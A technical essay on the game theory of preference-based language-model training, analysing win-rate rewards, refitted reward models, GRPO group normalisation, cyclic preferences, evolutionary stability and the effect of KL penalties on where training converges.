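### Win-rate reward

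Some methods define a response's reward as its chance of beating a sample from the current policy. One is Direct Nash Optimization, the method that Tsai and colleagues re-implemented and tested. Rosset and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, define the reward in round $t$ as

$$r_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The policy $\pi_t$ appears in the formula, so the reward depends on the mixture by definition. Whether the rank does too depends on the raters' preferences. Suppose they follow the Bradley-Terry model and three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2. Their win rates against populations of different quality are:

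| Score of the response | Population at score 0 | Population at score 1 | Population at score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Every reward falls as the population improves, but the responses keep the same order in every column. Under Bradley-Terry, this is true for any population. A response with a higher score is more likely to beat any given opponent, and its win rate is the average of these probabilities over the same opponents that every other response faces. The response with the highest score therefore has the highest win rate against every possible policy.

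The differences in win rate between responses do change with the population, sometimes by a lot. Against a population at score 0, responses with scores of 5 and 6 win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so training barely favors one over the other. Against a population at score 5, they win 50% and 73% of the time. Differences among very good responses therefore have little effect on training until the policy produces responses with similar scores.

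With a fixed reference policy, these sizes also affect where training ends, because training trades them off against the KL penalty. In the earlier example, responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 started at shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training with $\beta = 1$ took them to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If win rates replace those rewards, the shares settle at about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. The win rates differ by less than the rewards do, so the same penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

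The average win-rate reward also doesn't measure progress. A policy beats its own samples exactly half the time, so the average is always 0.5, however much the responses improve. To measure improvement, developers have to compare the policy with a fixed opponent, such as an earlier version.

In practice the dependence may be weaker than the formula suggests. Estimating a win rate for every response takes many comparisons, so in the version they ran, Tsai and colleagues had another language model rate the sampled responses against a rubric and used the ratings in place of win rates. To the extent that a rating depends only on the response itself, it behaves like the score of a fixed reward model.

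### A refitted reward model

Standard iterated RLHF does not define reward as a win rate, but refitting the reward model can similarly make a response's reward depend on what else the policy produces. A new policy changes which responses raters compare, so the fitted scores may change even though raters' preference between any two given responses stays the same.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, work out when this happens. Suppose that developers sample both responses in each comparison from a policy $\pi$, that they have unlimited data, and that the reward model can give each response any score. The fitted scores $r^\pi$ then satisfy

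$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r^\pi(y') - r^\pi(y)}}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

for every response $y$ that $\pi$ can produce. The right-hand side is the response's true win rate against $\pi$, and the left-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the true scores solve this equation for every policy, and refitting gives the same scores each time. If they do not, Munos and colleagues prove that some other policy with the same possible responses would lead to different scores.

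The left-hand side of the equation rises with $r^\pi(y)$, so a response with a higher true win rate must have a higher fitted score. Under these assumptions, a reward model refitted to the current policy's samples ranks responses exactly as win-rate reward would.

A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an example with three equal groups of raters, each with a different ranking. Overall, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the data contains no comparisons of A with C, the fitted model ranks A first and C last. Its scores imply that 80% of raters would choose A over C, but only a third would. If the data instead contains no comparisons of A with B, the model ranks B first.

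The ranking can also move without a cycle. Suppose A is a divisive answer, which 51% of raters put first and 45% put last, while B is acceptable to nearly everyone:

| Raters' ranking | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 41% |
| A, C, B | 10% |
| B, A, C | 4% |
| B, C, A | 45% |

A majority prefers A to B (51%), A to C (55%) and B to C (90%), so the majority's order is A, B, C. But if the policy gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the win rates of A, B and C against the policy's own responses are 0.54, 0.82 and 0.46. A reward model fitted to that policy's samples ranks B first because B does so well against C. Once C's share falls below about 3%, A moves ahead of B, but by at most one percentage point. If training continued on exact win rates, A would eventually take over, but its advantage is so small that a realistic run would probably stop while B was still common.

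Munos et al. and Pásztor et al. both note that Bradley-Terry scores can misorder responses even when preferences contain no cycle. Two responses keep the same order in every population only if one does at least as well as the other against every opponent. Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model always meet this condition, but preferences with a consistent majority order may not.

### Rewards normalised within a group

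GRPO scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the resulting advantage in a group of $G$ responses as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Normalizing rewards within a group of sampled responses looks like frequency dependence, because a response's advantage depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy produces them with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a large group, B's advantage (its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation) is about 0.75. If C's share rises to 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each, B's advantage falls to about −1.09. But C still ranks above B, and B above A.

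Subtracting the mean doesn't change the ranking because every response in the group loses the same amount. The replicator equation contains the same subtraction. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) confirm in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the mean leaves the direction of the average update unchanged when each reward depends on the response alone.

Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards changes the strength of selection. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups, every response has the same divisor, which is the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalised gap between right and wrong is 2. If 99% are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the gap is about 10.

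In small groups the divisor varies from sample to sample, but responses with fixed rewards still keep their order. With the same groupmates, a response with a higher reward never gets a lower advantage, and this remains true after averaging over the possible groupmates.

When rewards are noisy, training can favour the response with the lower average reward. In a group of two, the formula gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards were. Vojnovic and Yun point out that training then maximises a win rate, not an average reward. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on comparing policies, gives an example in which one option scores 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise, while another scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. The second option has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.70, but the first wins 70% of comparisons between them.

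If these options are classes of responses, GRPO with groups of two can favour either, depending on what else the policy produces. When the policy mostly produces a third class that always scores 0.5, the steady class wins nearly every comparison and the volatile class wins about 70%, so training favours the steady class. Once the steady class is common, training favours the volatile one. Large groups, or a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of rewards, would favour the steady class throughout.

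### Rewards designed to depend on the group

Developers sometimes introduce frequency dependence on purpose. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, and several recent methods counter this by rewarding a response for differing from others in its group. In one version that Gao and colleagues analyse, a response's reward is its quality plus $\lambda$ times the fraction of other responses in its group that have a different answer. This bonus shrinks as an answer becomes more common, so the second-best answer can receive a higher reward than the best one when the best is common. Selection can then maintain a mixture of answers, as it does with strategies in the hawk-dove game.

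GRPO weakens this effect because a response that differs from its groupmates raises their rewards as well as its own, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each. Gao and colleagues show that in a group of $K$ responses, the average update gives the bonus only $(K-2)/(K-1)$ of its stated weight. With two responses this fraction is zero, because either both receive the bonus or neither does, and subtracting the mean cancels it.

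They tested the prediction on a 9-billion-parameter language model choosing among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. With groups of two, the model ended up always choosing the best option, even when $\lambda$ was 5. With groups of four and the same $\lambda$, their formula gives shares of about 42%, 27%, 18% and 12%. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from it by a total of at most 0.018 across the four options.

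The same problem appeared when they trained the model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion surveys. GRPO with two samples per question pushed the model towards the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which also credits each response for its effect on the rewards of the other responses in its group, reduced the error to 0.08. The match between prediction and result is unusually close for this field, although the four-option test is much simpler than open-ended writing.

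A reward can also combine group normalisation with win rates. In one case, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a response with its average pairwise score against its groupmates, normalised as in GRPO. According to Gao and colleagues, subtracting the mean in a group of $K$ responses multiplies the win rate's weight by $K/(K-1)$, which doubles it in a group of two. The win rate does not cancel, because one response's win is another's loss. The factor is the same for every response, so under Bradley-Terry preferences it does not change their order.

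### What it takes to redirect selection

The result for Bradley-Terry preferences concerns single responses. It can fail for mixtures, which matter because responses share weights, so training may not be able to make one more likely without also making another more likely. In an example from Munos and colleagues, a weak response has a score of 0, a middling one 0.69 and a strong one 2.20. Suppose the policy can produce the strong response only if it produces the weak one twice as often. This mixture has a higher average score than the middling response, 0.73 against 0.69, but loses to it in 50 of 99 comparisons.

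Which of the two options wins more often also depends on the opponents. Against a population at score 0, the package wins 63% of comparisons and the middling response wins 67%. Against a population at score 2.20, the package wins 23% and the middling response wins 18%. The package does better against strong opponents because a third of its responses are strong, while the middling response rarely beats such opponents.

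If training can adjust each response separately and developers have not built frequency dependence into the reward, a change in the policy's output can make selection favour a different response in only a few ways. Raters' preferences may depart from Bradley-Terry so that one response does better than another against some opponents and worse against others, as happens in a cycle and with the divisive answer. The reward model's errors may change with the data, even under Bradley-Terry preferences, when comparisons are few or the model is too limited to fit them. Raters' standards may shift as they read more of the policy's output. Noisy rewards in small normalised groups can have the same effect. Without any of these, the policy's output affects only how strongly selection favours the best response.

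## When is the end point of win-rate training evolutionarily stable?

Training on win rates pits a policy against itself, which makes it a game between two copies of one player. Munos and colleagues define this preference game as follows. Two players each choose a policy, both policies respond to the same prompt, and a rater picks one of the responses. A player's payoff is the probability that the rater picks that player's response:

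$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, aims for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists and that it wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. If both players use it, they are in Nash equilibrium.

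The method also replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one a rater would pick. A preference model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to give each response a single score. With unlimited data, its prediction for a pair of responses doesn't depend on which policy produced them, so frequency dependence comes only from the opponent. Developers can therefore keep the model from round to round and add new comparisons to its training data.

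Every policy ties with itself, so the payoff at equilibrium doesn't measure quality. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by the duality gap, which in this game is twice the amount by which the best challenger's win rate exceeds one half. A gap of zero means no available response beats the policy, but all the available responses may be poor.

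### An ESS has to beat every other response

Without a KL penalty, the preference game has an ESS exactly when it has a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response in more than half of comparisons. This follows from the definition of an ESS and the fact that the two players' payoffs add up to 1.

The second ESS condition, which breaks ties by comparing payoffs against the mutant, can never hold in the preference game. If a mutant $\mu$ ties with a resident policy $\sigma$, then $P(\sigma \succ \mu)$ and $P(\mu \succ \mu)$ both equal $\tfrac12$, but the condition requires the first to be larger. An ESS therefore has to beat every other policy with probability above $\tfrac12$.

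This rules out mixtures. Suppose $\sigma$ gives positive probability to two or more responses. Their average win rate against $\sigma$, weighted by probability, is the win rate of $\sigma$ against itself, which is one half. They can't all be below average, so at least one of them wins half or more of its comparisons with $\sigma$. A policy that always gave this response would be a mutant that $\sigma$ fails to beat.

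The only remaining candidate is a policy that always gives the same response $y^*$. For this policy to be an ESS, $y^*$ must beat every other response, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Conversely, if $y^*$ is a Condorcet winner, any other policy sometimes gives a response that loses to $y^*$ on average, and it can only tie when it gives $y^*$ itself. Its win rate against $y^*$ is therefore below one half, so always giving $y^*$ is an ESS.

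Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, prove a similar result for Nash equilibria. A finite symmetric zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one option, unless every option loses to some other option. They call the exceptions generalised rock-paper-scissors games. Their condition is weaker than the one for an ESS because it allows ties. As long as one option is unbeaten, the equilibrium exists even if other options form a cycle.

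If raters are indifferent between two wordings of a language model's best answer, neither wording is an ESS, because each ties with the other. When a share $\varepsilon$ of the population uses the second wording, all the payoffs are one half, so selection neither spreads the second wording nor removes it, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Biologists call a strategy neutrally stable if mutants can tie with it but not do better. Every equilibrium strategy in the preference game, including the mixed ones, is at least neutrally stable. A result stricter than neutral stability requires treating each class of equivalent responses as one type.

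The condition must also hold for each prompt separately. If one prompt has no Condorcet winner, a challenger can copy the policy on every other prompt, change its answers to that one, and at least tie overall. A policy that covers many prompts is therefore an ESS only if it gives the Condorcet winner on every prompt.

If a response $y^*$ is a Condorcet winner, selection converges to it. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of its share grows at the rate $P(y^* \succ \pi) - \tfrac12$, which stays positive until $y^*$ is the only response left. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) shows that multiplicative weights also converge to a strategy that is evolutionarily stable against mutants in any proportion, provided the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule. A Condorcet winner is such a strategy because it beats every mixture that contains any other response.

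Convergence to an ESS can take many steps. In the earlier example of the divisive answer, A is the ESS, but only 51% of raters prefer it to B. Once C is gone, A's log odds against B grow by 0.01 per step with $\eta = 1$, so going from equal shares to odds of 100 to 1 takes about 460 steps.

### How often is there such a response?

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner, unless two responses tie for first place. The case to worry about is a cycle at the top. The earlier example of three equal groups has such a cycle and therefore has no ESS. One group ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but when their choices are added up, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by a two-thirds majority.

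Such cycles are fairly rare by chance when there are few responses. If three raters each ranked three responses at random, 12 of the $6^3 = 216$ equally likely combinations would produce a cycle, or about 6%. With very many raters the figure is about 9%. It rises with the number of responses, and with ten there is no Condorcet winner about half the time. Real raters don't choose at random, and a widely shared preference for one response makes a cycle less likely. But a language model can give far more than ten answers to a prompt.

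As evidence that populations have cyclic preferences, Chen and colleagues cite a 1954 paper by Kenneth May, who asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. A majority preferred the first to the second (39 to 23), the second to the third (57 to 5), and the third to the first (33 to 29). If three of those 33 students had chosen differently, there would have been no cycle.

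A little evidence about AI judges comes from an experiment by Munos and colleagues, in which a large language model compared 14 policies for summarising text, two at a time. One policy beat each of the other 13, with win rates from 53% to 98%, so there was a Condorcet winner. Three of the other policies formed a cycle, but the win rates within it were only about 51%, so it may be noise. All these win rates are averages over many texts and could hide cycles on individual texts.

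*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier papers for its claim that human preferences are often non-transitive, meaning they contain cycles. The data on May's students and the 14 policies don't show how often cycles occur among a current model's best answers to the same prompt. That rate determines how often an ESS is missing, since cycles among worse answers don't matter. Near-ties may well be a more common obstacle, because a model can usually phrase its best answer in several equally good ways.

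### What training does in a cycle

The preference game with three equal groups still has a Nash equilibrium, which is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. Against this mixture, each response meets itself a third of the time and ties. It meets its two rivals equally often, winning two thirds of its comparisons with one and one third with the other. Its average win rate is one half, so every policy does equally well against the mixture. The mixture is not an ESS because a policy that always gives A ties with it.

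Munos and colleagues see mixtures like this as an advantage of their method when people disagree. Suppose 34% of raters are in the group that ranks A first, and the other two groups have 33% each. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair scores A slightly above the others, and without a KL penalty, a policy that maximises this score produces only A. If the extra percentage point moves to the group that ranks C first, the policy produces only C. The equilibrium of the preference game hardly changes. Each response's share is 1 minus twice the fraction of raters who rank it second, so the shares stay between 32% and 34%.

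But the equilibrium does not represent the groups in proportion to their size, and a small change in group sizes can shift it abruptly. With groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, the shares of A, B and C are 40%, 20% and 40%, although B and C are the favourites of equally many raters. If the first group grows to 49% and the others have 25.5% each, the shares are 49%, 2% and 49%. If the first group grows to 51%, A is a Condorcet winner and its share is 100%.

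An equilibrium is also useless as a prediction unless training reaches it. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves that if an equilibrium uses every option, its KL divergence from the current shares stays constant under the replicator equation. The shares therefore never reach it unless they start there. With three options they follow closed loops, but with more they need not repeat exactly.

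If no equilibrium uses every option, the options that appear in no equilibrium die out. The fate of the rest can depend on the starting shares. Boone and Piliouras add a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors that loses heavily to the other three. When all four start with equal shares, the population converges to equal shares of the first three. When the starting shares are 3/16, 5/16, 1/4 and 1/4, the fourth option still disappears, but the other three cycle permanently. A policy may therefore not settle even after training removes its bad responses.

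With the two-thirds majorities above, one circuit near the even mixture takes about 65 units of time, or 65 steps of multiplicative weights with $\eta = 1$. But discrete steps drift outwards, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors simulation. With $\eta = 1$, a small deviation from the even mixture grows by about 35% per circuit. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With $\eta = 10$, a circuit takes ten times as many steps and the deviation grows by about 3%.

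As the spiral widens, the policy gives almost only A for a while, then almost only C, then almost only B, and then A again. Each of these policies beats the one before it in about two thirds of comparisons. A developer who tested every new version against the last would see continual improvement, even though the policy keeps cycling through the same three responses. Whenever multiplicative weights are trained on win rates, each step moves probability towards responses that beat the current policy, so the new policy always beats the old one unless all the win rates are equal.

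In practice, the spiral may end because training accidentally loses a response, which selection can't bring back. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call such dynamics non-innovative. Suppose training loses B while the policy is giving mostly A. C then replaces A, and no remaining response beats C. C is now an ESS relative to the surviving responses, even though two thirds of raters prefer B.

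The time average still converges to an equilibrium under the replicator equation, but to use it developers have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each prompt, or train another model to imitate the mixture. Munos and colleagues see the memory needed to store these versions as a serious obstacle for large language models, so they look for a method whose latest policy converges.

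### What a fixed reference policy changes

A KL penalty to a fixed reference policy solves this problem by changing the game. Each player now receives its win rate minus the penalty on its own policy:

$$u(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Against a given opponent $\sigma$, the win rates of all the responses are fixed, so the best policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF. It is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \sigma)/\beta}$, and any other policy gets strictly less. At equilibrium, $\sigma$ is its own best reply, so it is the only one. For every mutant $\mu$,

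$$u(\sigma, \sigma) - u(\mu, \sigma) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu \,\|\, \sigma\big)$$

The right-hand side is positive unless $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the same, so $\sigma$ is an ESS even if it is a mixture. Because the two win rates add up to 1, the residents have the same advantage when they meet mutants, so the mutants do worse by this amount however common they are. In the three-group example with an even reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that always gives A does worse than the even mixture by $0.1 \ln 3$, or about 0.11, whereas the two would tie without the penalty.

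Munos and colleagues prove that there is only one such equilibrium. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ were different equilibria, $\sigma_2$ would do worse against $\sigma_1$ than $\sigma_1$ does against itself, and $\sigma_1$ would do worse against $\sigma_2$ than $\sigma_2$ does against itself. Adding these two inequalities gives a contradiction, because both sides total 1 minus the two penalties.

The penalty also makes the equilibrium attract the policy. If the policy follows the replicator equation with the penalised reward, then

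$$\frac{d}{dt} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\sigma \,\|\, \pi_t\big) = -\beta\,\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\sigma \,\|\, \pi_t\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t \,\|\, \sigma\big)\Big]$$

The win rates cancel out of this formula because one response's win is another's loss. When $\beta = 0$ and the equilibrium uses every response, the divergence stays constant, as Boone and Piliouras found. Any positive $\beta$ makes it shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\beta t}$, which turns the loop into an inward spiral.

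This stability comes entirely from the penalty, not from raters' preferences. The same proof works for any reference policy that gives every response some probability. If $\beta$ is very large, the equilibrium is almost identical to the reference policy, even if that policy is bad. The table below shows the equilibrium of the three-group cycle when the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The last column gives the win rate of the best challenger, ignoring the penalty.

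| Policy | A | B | C | Best challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | C, 55% |
| Equilibrium, β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.11 | C, 56% |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | C, 57% |
| Equilibrium, β = 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 | C, 51% |

Each of the three equilibria is an ESS of its own penalised game, but raters prefer C to all of them. The policy gets close to the even mixture only when the penalty weight $\beta$ is small, and its attraction to the equilibrium is then weak too. Chen and colleagues object to penalised methods because the policy converges to the solution of the penalised game, not the original one.

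When preferences form a cycle, training has a stable end point if the reference policy stays fixed, but not if developers reset it to the current policy before each step and score responses against that same policy. In that case the update is plain multiplicative weights again, and the outward spiral returns.

Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, to reach the penalised equilibrium in discrete steps. It trains the policy against an opponent that lies between the current policy and the reference. They prove that after $T$ steps the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the latest policy is at most $8/\big(\beta^2 (T+1)\big)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps, though far fewer may be enough. The proof assumes a policy stored as a table.

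Munos and colleagues also tried a version for neural networks in their summarisation experiment, varying how heavily the opponent was weighted towards the starting policy. Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 gave the best results. With a weight of 0.125, the trained policy beat one trained purely against itself in 59% of comparisons and one trained only against the starting policy in 84%. They did not tune each method separately, and they present the experiment as an illustration of the method, not as proof that it is better. The experiment doesn't test resistance to invasion, but it suggests that weighting the opponent partly towards the starting policy can help in a real network.

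### How the penalty differs from mutation

Biology has no general equivalent of this penalty. An animal doesn't usually lose fitness merely because its mix of behaviours differs from that of its ancestors. Mutation is the nearest thing. Suppose individuals mutate at rate $m$ and the mutants belong to the various types in fixed proportions $q_i$. The replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f) + m\,(q_i - p_i)$$

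In the three-group cycle with equal $q_i$, mutation at rate $m$ also turns the loop into an inward spiral. Near the even mixture, it damps the cycle exactly as fast as a KL penalty with $\beta = m$ and an even reference policy.

Mutation and a KL penalty with $q_i$ as the reference behave differently when a type's share is far from $q_i$. If the share is a hundredth of $q_i$, mutation adds $99m$ to the type's growth rate, compared with a type whose share equals $q_i$, while the penalty adds only $\beta \ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. The penalty therefore raises the growth rate of a response that has almost disappeared much less than mutation would.

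Mutation also leaves the payoffs unchanged. A mutant that always gives A still does as well as the residents of the even mixture, so the mixture is still not an ESS, even though the population returns to it after a disturbance. Under the KL penalty, the same mutant does worse than the residents. An observer could see the same steady mixture in both cases, and could tell them apart only by introducing a competing policy and checking whether it did worse than the residents.

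### Reaching the mixture without a penalty

Another approach keeps the original game and changes the learning rule. Plain multiplicative weights spiral outwards because each step uses win rates that are out of date by the time the step ends. If a step could use the win rates against the policy it was about to produce, the spiral would turn inwards. Those win rates aren't available in advance, but one can estimate them from the recent trend.

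This is the idea behind optimistic multiplicative weights, which Chen and colleagues apply to the preference game. Let $w_t(y)$ be the win rate of response $y$ against the policy at step $t$. The update can be written as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{2 w_t(y) - w_{t-1}(y)}{\eta}\right)$$

If a response's win rate has just fallen from 0.60 to 0.58, the rule extrapolates the drop and uses 0.56. The policy therefore starts to lower a response's probability before the response has lost its advantage. In the three-group cycle with $\eta = 1$, a small deviation from the even mixture shrinks by about a quarter per circuit, whereas under the plain rule it grows by about a third.

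Chen and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium whenever some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. After an initial period, the policy's divergence from equilibrium falls exponentially. Earlier proofs covered only games with a single equilibrium, and their bounds on convergence time grew exponentially as the smallest probability in the equilibrium shrank. The new bound on the initial period typically grows as the inverse sixth power of that probability.

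The theorem covers only games in which every response has some probability at equilibrium, a condition that is hard to meet in practice. A language model can produce countless responses that lose to almost everything, and these have no probability in any equilibrium. Even rock-paper-scissors with a bad fourth option, the example from Boone and Piliouras, falls outside the theorem. So does any game in which a Condorcet winner beats at least one other response, because its only equilibrium gives the other responses no probability. In the games the theorem does cover, plain selection would cycle forever.

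Chen and colleagues ran experiments on random preference games, with 10 responses for policies stored as tables and 100 for neural networks. With tables, the optimistic rule converged exponentially in every game, while methods with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.001$ stopped at a duality gap that depended on $\beta$. With neural networks, the optimistic rule still did better than the alternatives, though its duality gap fluctuated. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test the rule on a large language model.

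Even when the optimistic rule converges to a mixture, the mixture isn't an ESS. The rule changes how the policy moves but not the payoffs, so a policy that always gives A still ties with the mixture. The end point attracts the policy but doesn't resist invasion, as in the three-type game described earlier. Attraction may be all that matters for a developer who trains one policy and releases it, but resistance to invasion matters if the policy will later have to compete with others.

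Wu and colleagues train the policy against several opponents at once, which can be earlier versions of itself. In their basic update, the next policy is proportional to the geometric mean of the opponents' policies, multiplied by an exponential of each response's average win rate against them. When preferences form a cycle, this update can cancel the rotation. Suppose three opponents favor A, B and C respectively, each giving its favored response almost always and to the same extent. Every response then has the same average win rate, the geometric mean is the even mixture, and the policy moves there in one step.

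Wu and colleagues' general guarantee is weaker. If all the players share one judge, the average of the policies over $T$ steps approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the latest policy may still cycle. Their full objective includes a KL penalty to a reference policy, so its equilibrium policy is the only best reply to opponents who all use it, as in the two-player game. They also train with several judges that have different preferences and report good results, but they have no convergence proof for this case. With different judges, one player's gain need not be another's loss, so the argument that only a Condorcet winner can be an ESS no longer applies.

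## Where do alternating policy and reward-model updates come to rest?

Standard iterated RLHF does not train the policy against an opponent. It alternates between optimising the policy and refitting the reward model, and it rests when neither step changes anything. This happens at a joint fixed point, a policy $\pi^*$ and a set of scores $r^*$ such that

1. $\pi^*$ maximises the average of $r^*$ minus the KL penalty, and
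2. $r^*$ predicts raters' choices between responses sampled from $\pi^*$ at least as well as any other scores the reward model can represent.

A joint fixed point is a Nash equilibrium between the policy, whose payoff is its penalised reward, and the reward model, whose payoff is its accuracy. This game is not zero-sum, so results for the zero-sum preference game don't carry over automatically. A joint fixed point also doesn't guarantee that the policy is good, or that the reward model is right about responses the policy doesn't produce.

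### The ideal case

Suppose raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons are unlimited, the policy gives every response nonzero probability, and the reward model can represent any scores. Refitting the reward model then recovers the true scores $r$, up to a constant, whichever policy produced the data. With a fixed reference policy, one round of full optimisation makes the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and later rounds don't change it.

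This is the only joint fixed point, and training reaches it from any start. A response's score doesn't depend on what else the policy produces, so there is no frequency dependence. Any other policy $\mu$ has a penalised reward lower than that of $\pi^*$ by $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so $\pi^*$ resists invasion, but only in the way the fittest type does when fitness is constant.

The assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model is essential, because without it the refitted scores depend on which policy produced the data, as Munos and colleagues proved. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove the same for direct preference optimisation, which with unlimited data gives the same policy as full optimisation against the refitted scores. When nearly all the sampled responses are one of two, the fitted scores must match how often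 raters prefer one to the other. So if every sampling distribution gives the same scores, those scores must match raters' preferences for every pair, which means the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

With a limited number of comparisons, the refitted scores vary a little from round to round, so the policy moves around the fixed point without settling exactly on it. A small $\beta$ makes these movements larger. When $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 in the difference between two scores changes the odds between the responses by a factor of about 2.7.

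The fixed point depends on the reference policy. Chen, He and colleagues use a geometric mixture as the reference, with weight $\alpha$ on the current policy and $1-\alpha$ on the original one. In the ideal case, the loop then ends where it would with a fixed reference and a penalty of only $\beta(1-\alpha)$. In the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and starting shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting $\beta = 1$ leaves the best response with 34% under a fixed reference and 99.99% with $\alpha = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy converges to the best response alone.

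### Refitting in a cycle

Suppose preferences form the three-group cycle, in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the policy produces almost only A, nearly every informative comparison includes A. Raters choose C over A two thirds of the time, so C's fitted score is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, above A's. They choose B over A one third of the time, so B's score is about 0.69 below A's. These scores imply that C would beat B 80% of the time, though it would actually win only a third of the time. But the policy produces B and C so rarely that the data contains almost no comparisons between them.

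With an even reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, full optimisation against these scores gives C odds of 1,024 to 1 over A. The next comparisons are nearly all against C, so the fitted scores change again:

| Policy gives mostly | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next policy gives mostly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | C |
| C | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | B |
| B | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | A |

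Each reward model is the best possible fit to its data, and each policy is optimal under the reward model it was trained on. The policy and reward model keep changing because each new policy changes the data used to fit the next reward model.

The loop has a joint fixed point where the policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Every response then wins half its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal and optimisation returns the same even mixture. Whether training reaches this point depends on the penalty $\beta$. Near the even mixture, a response's fitted score is about four times the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half, because the logistic curve has a slope of one quarter at its centre. Each round therefore multiplies a small deviation by $0.385/\beta$. Deviations shrink towards zero if $\beta$ is above 0.385 and grow if it is below.

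In the preference game, by contrast, any positive penalty towards a fixed reference policy made the policy spiral inward. That result assumed small steps and continuously updated rewards. Here developers optimise the policy fully before they refit the reward model, so the policy overshoots.

Chen, He and colleagues derive a similar condition for identity preference optimisation, a method in which a response's reward is its win rate against the sampling distribution. They also allow only a fraction $\lambda$ of the compared responses to come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed distribution. In a three-way cycle with majorities of $\tfrac12 + a$ and an even reference, the even mixture is unstable if

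$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

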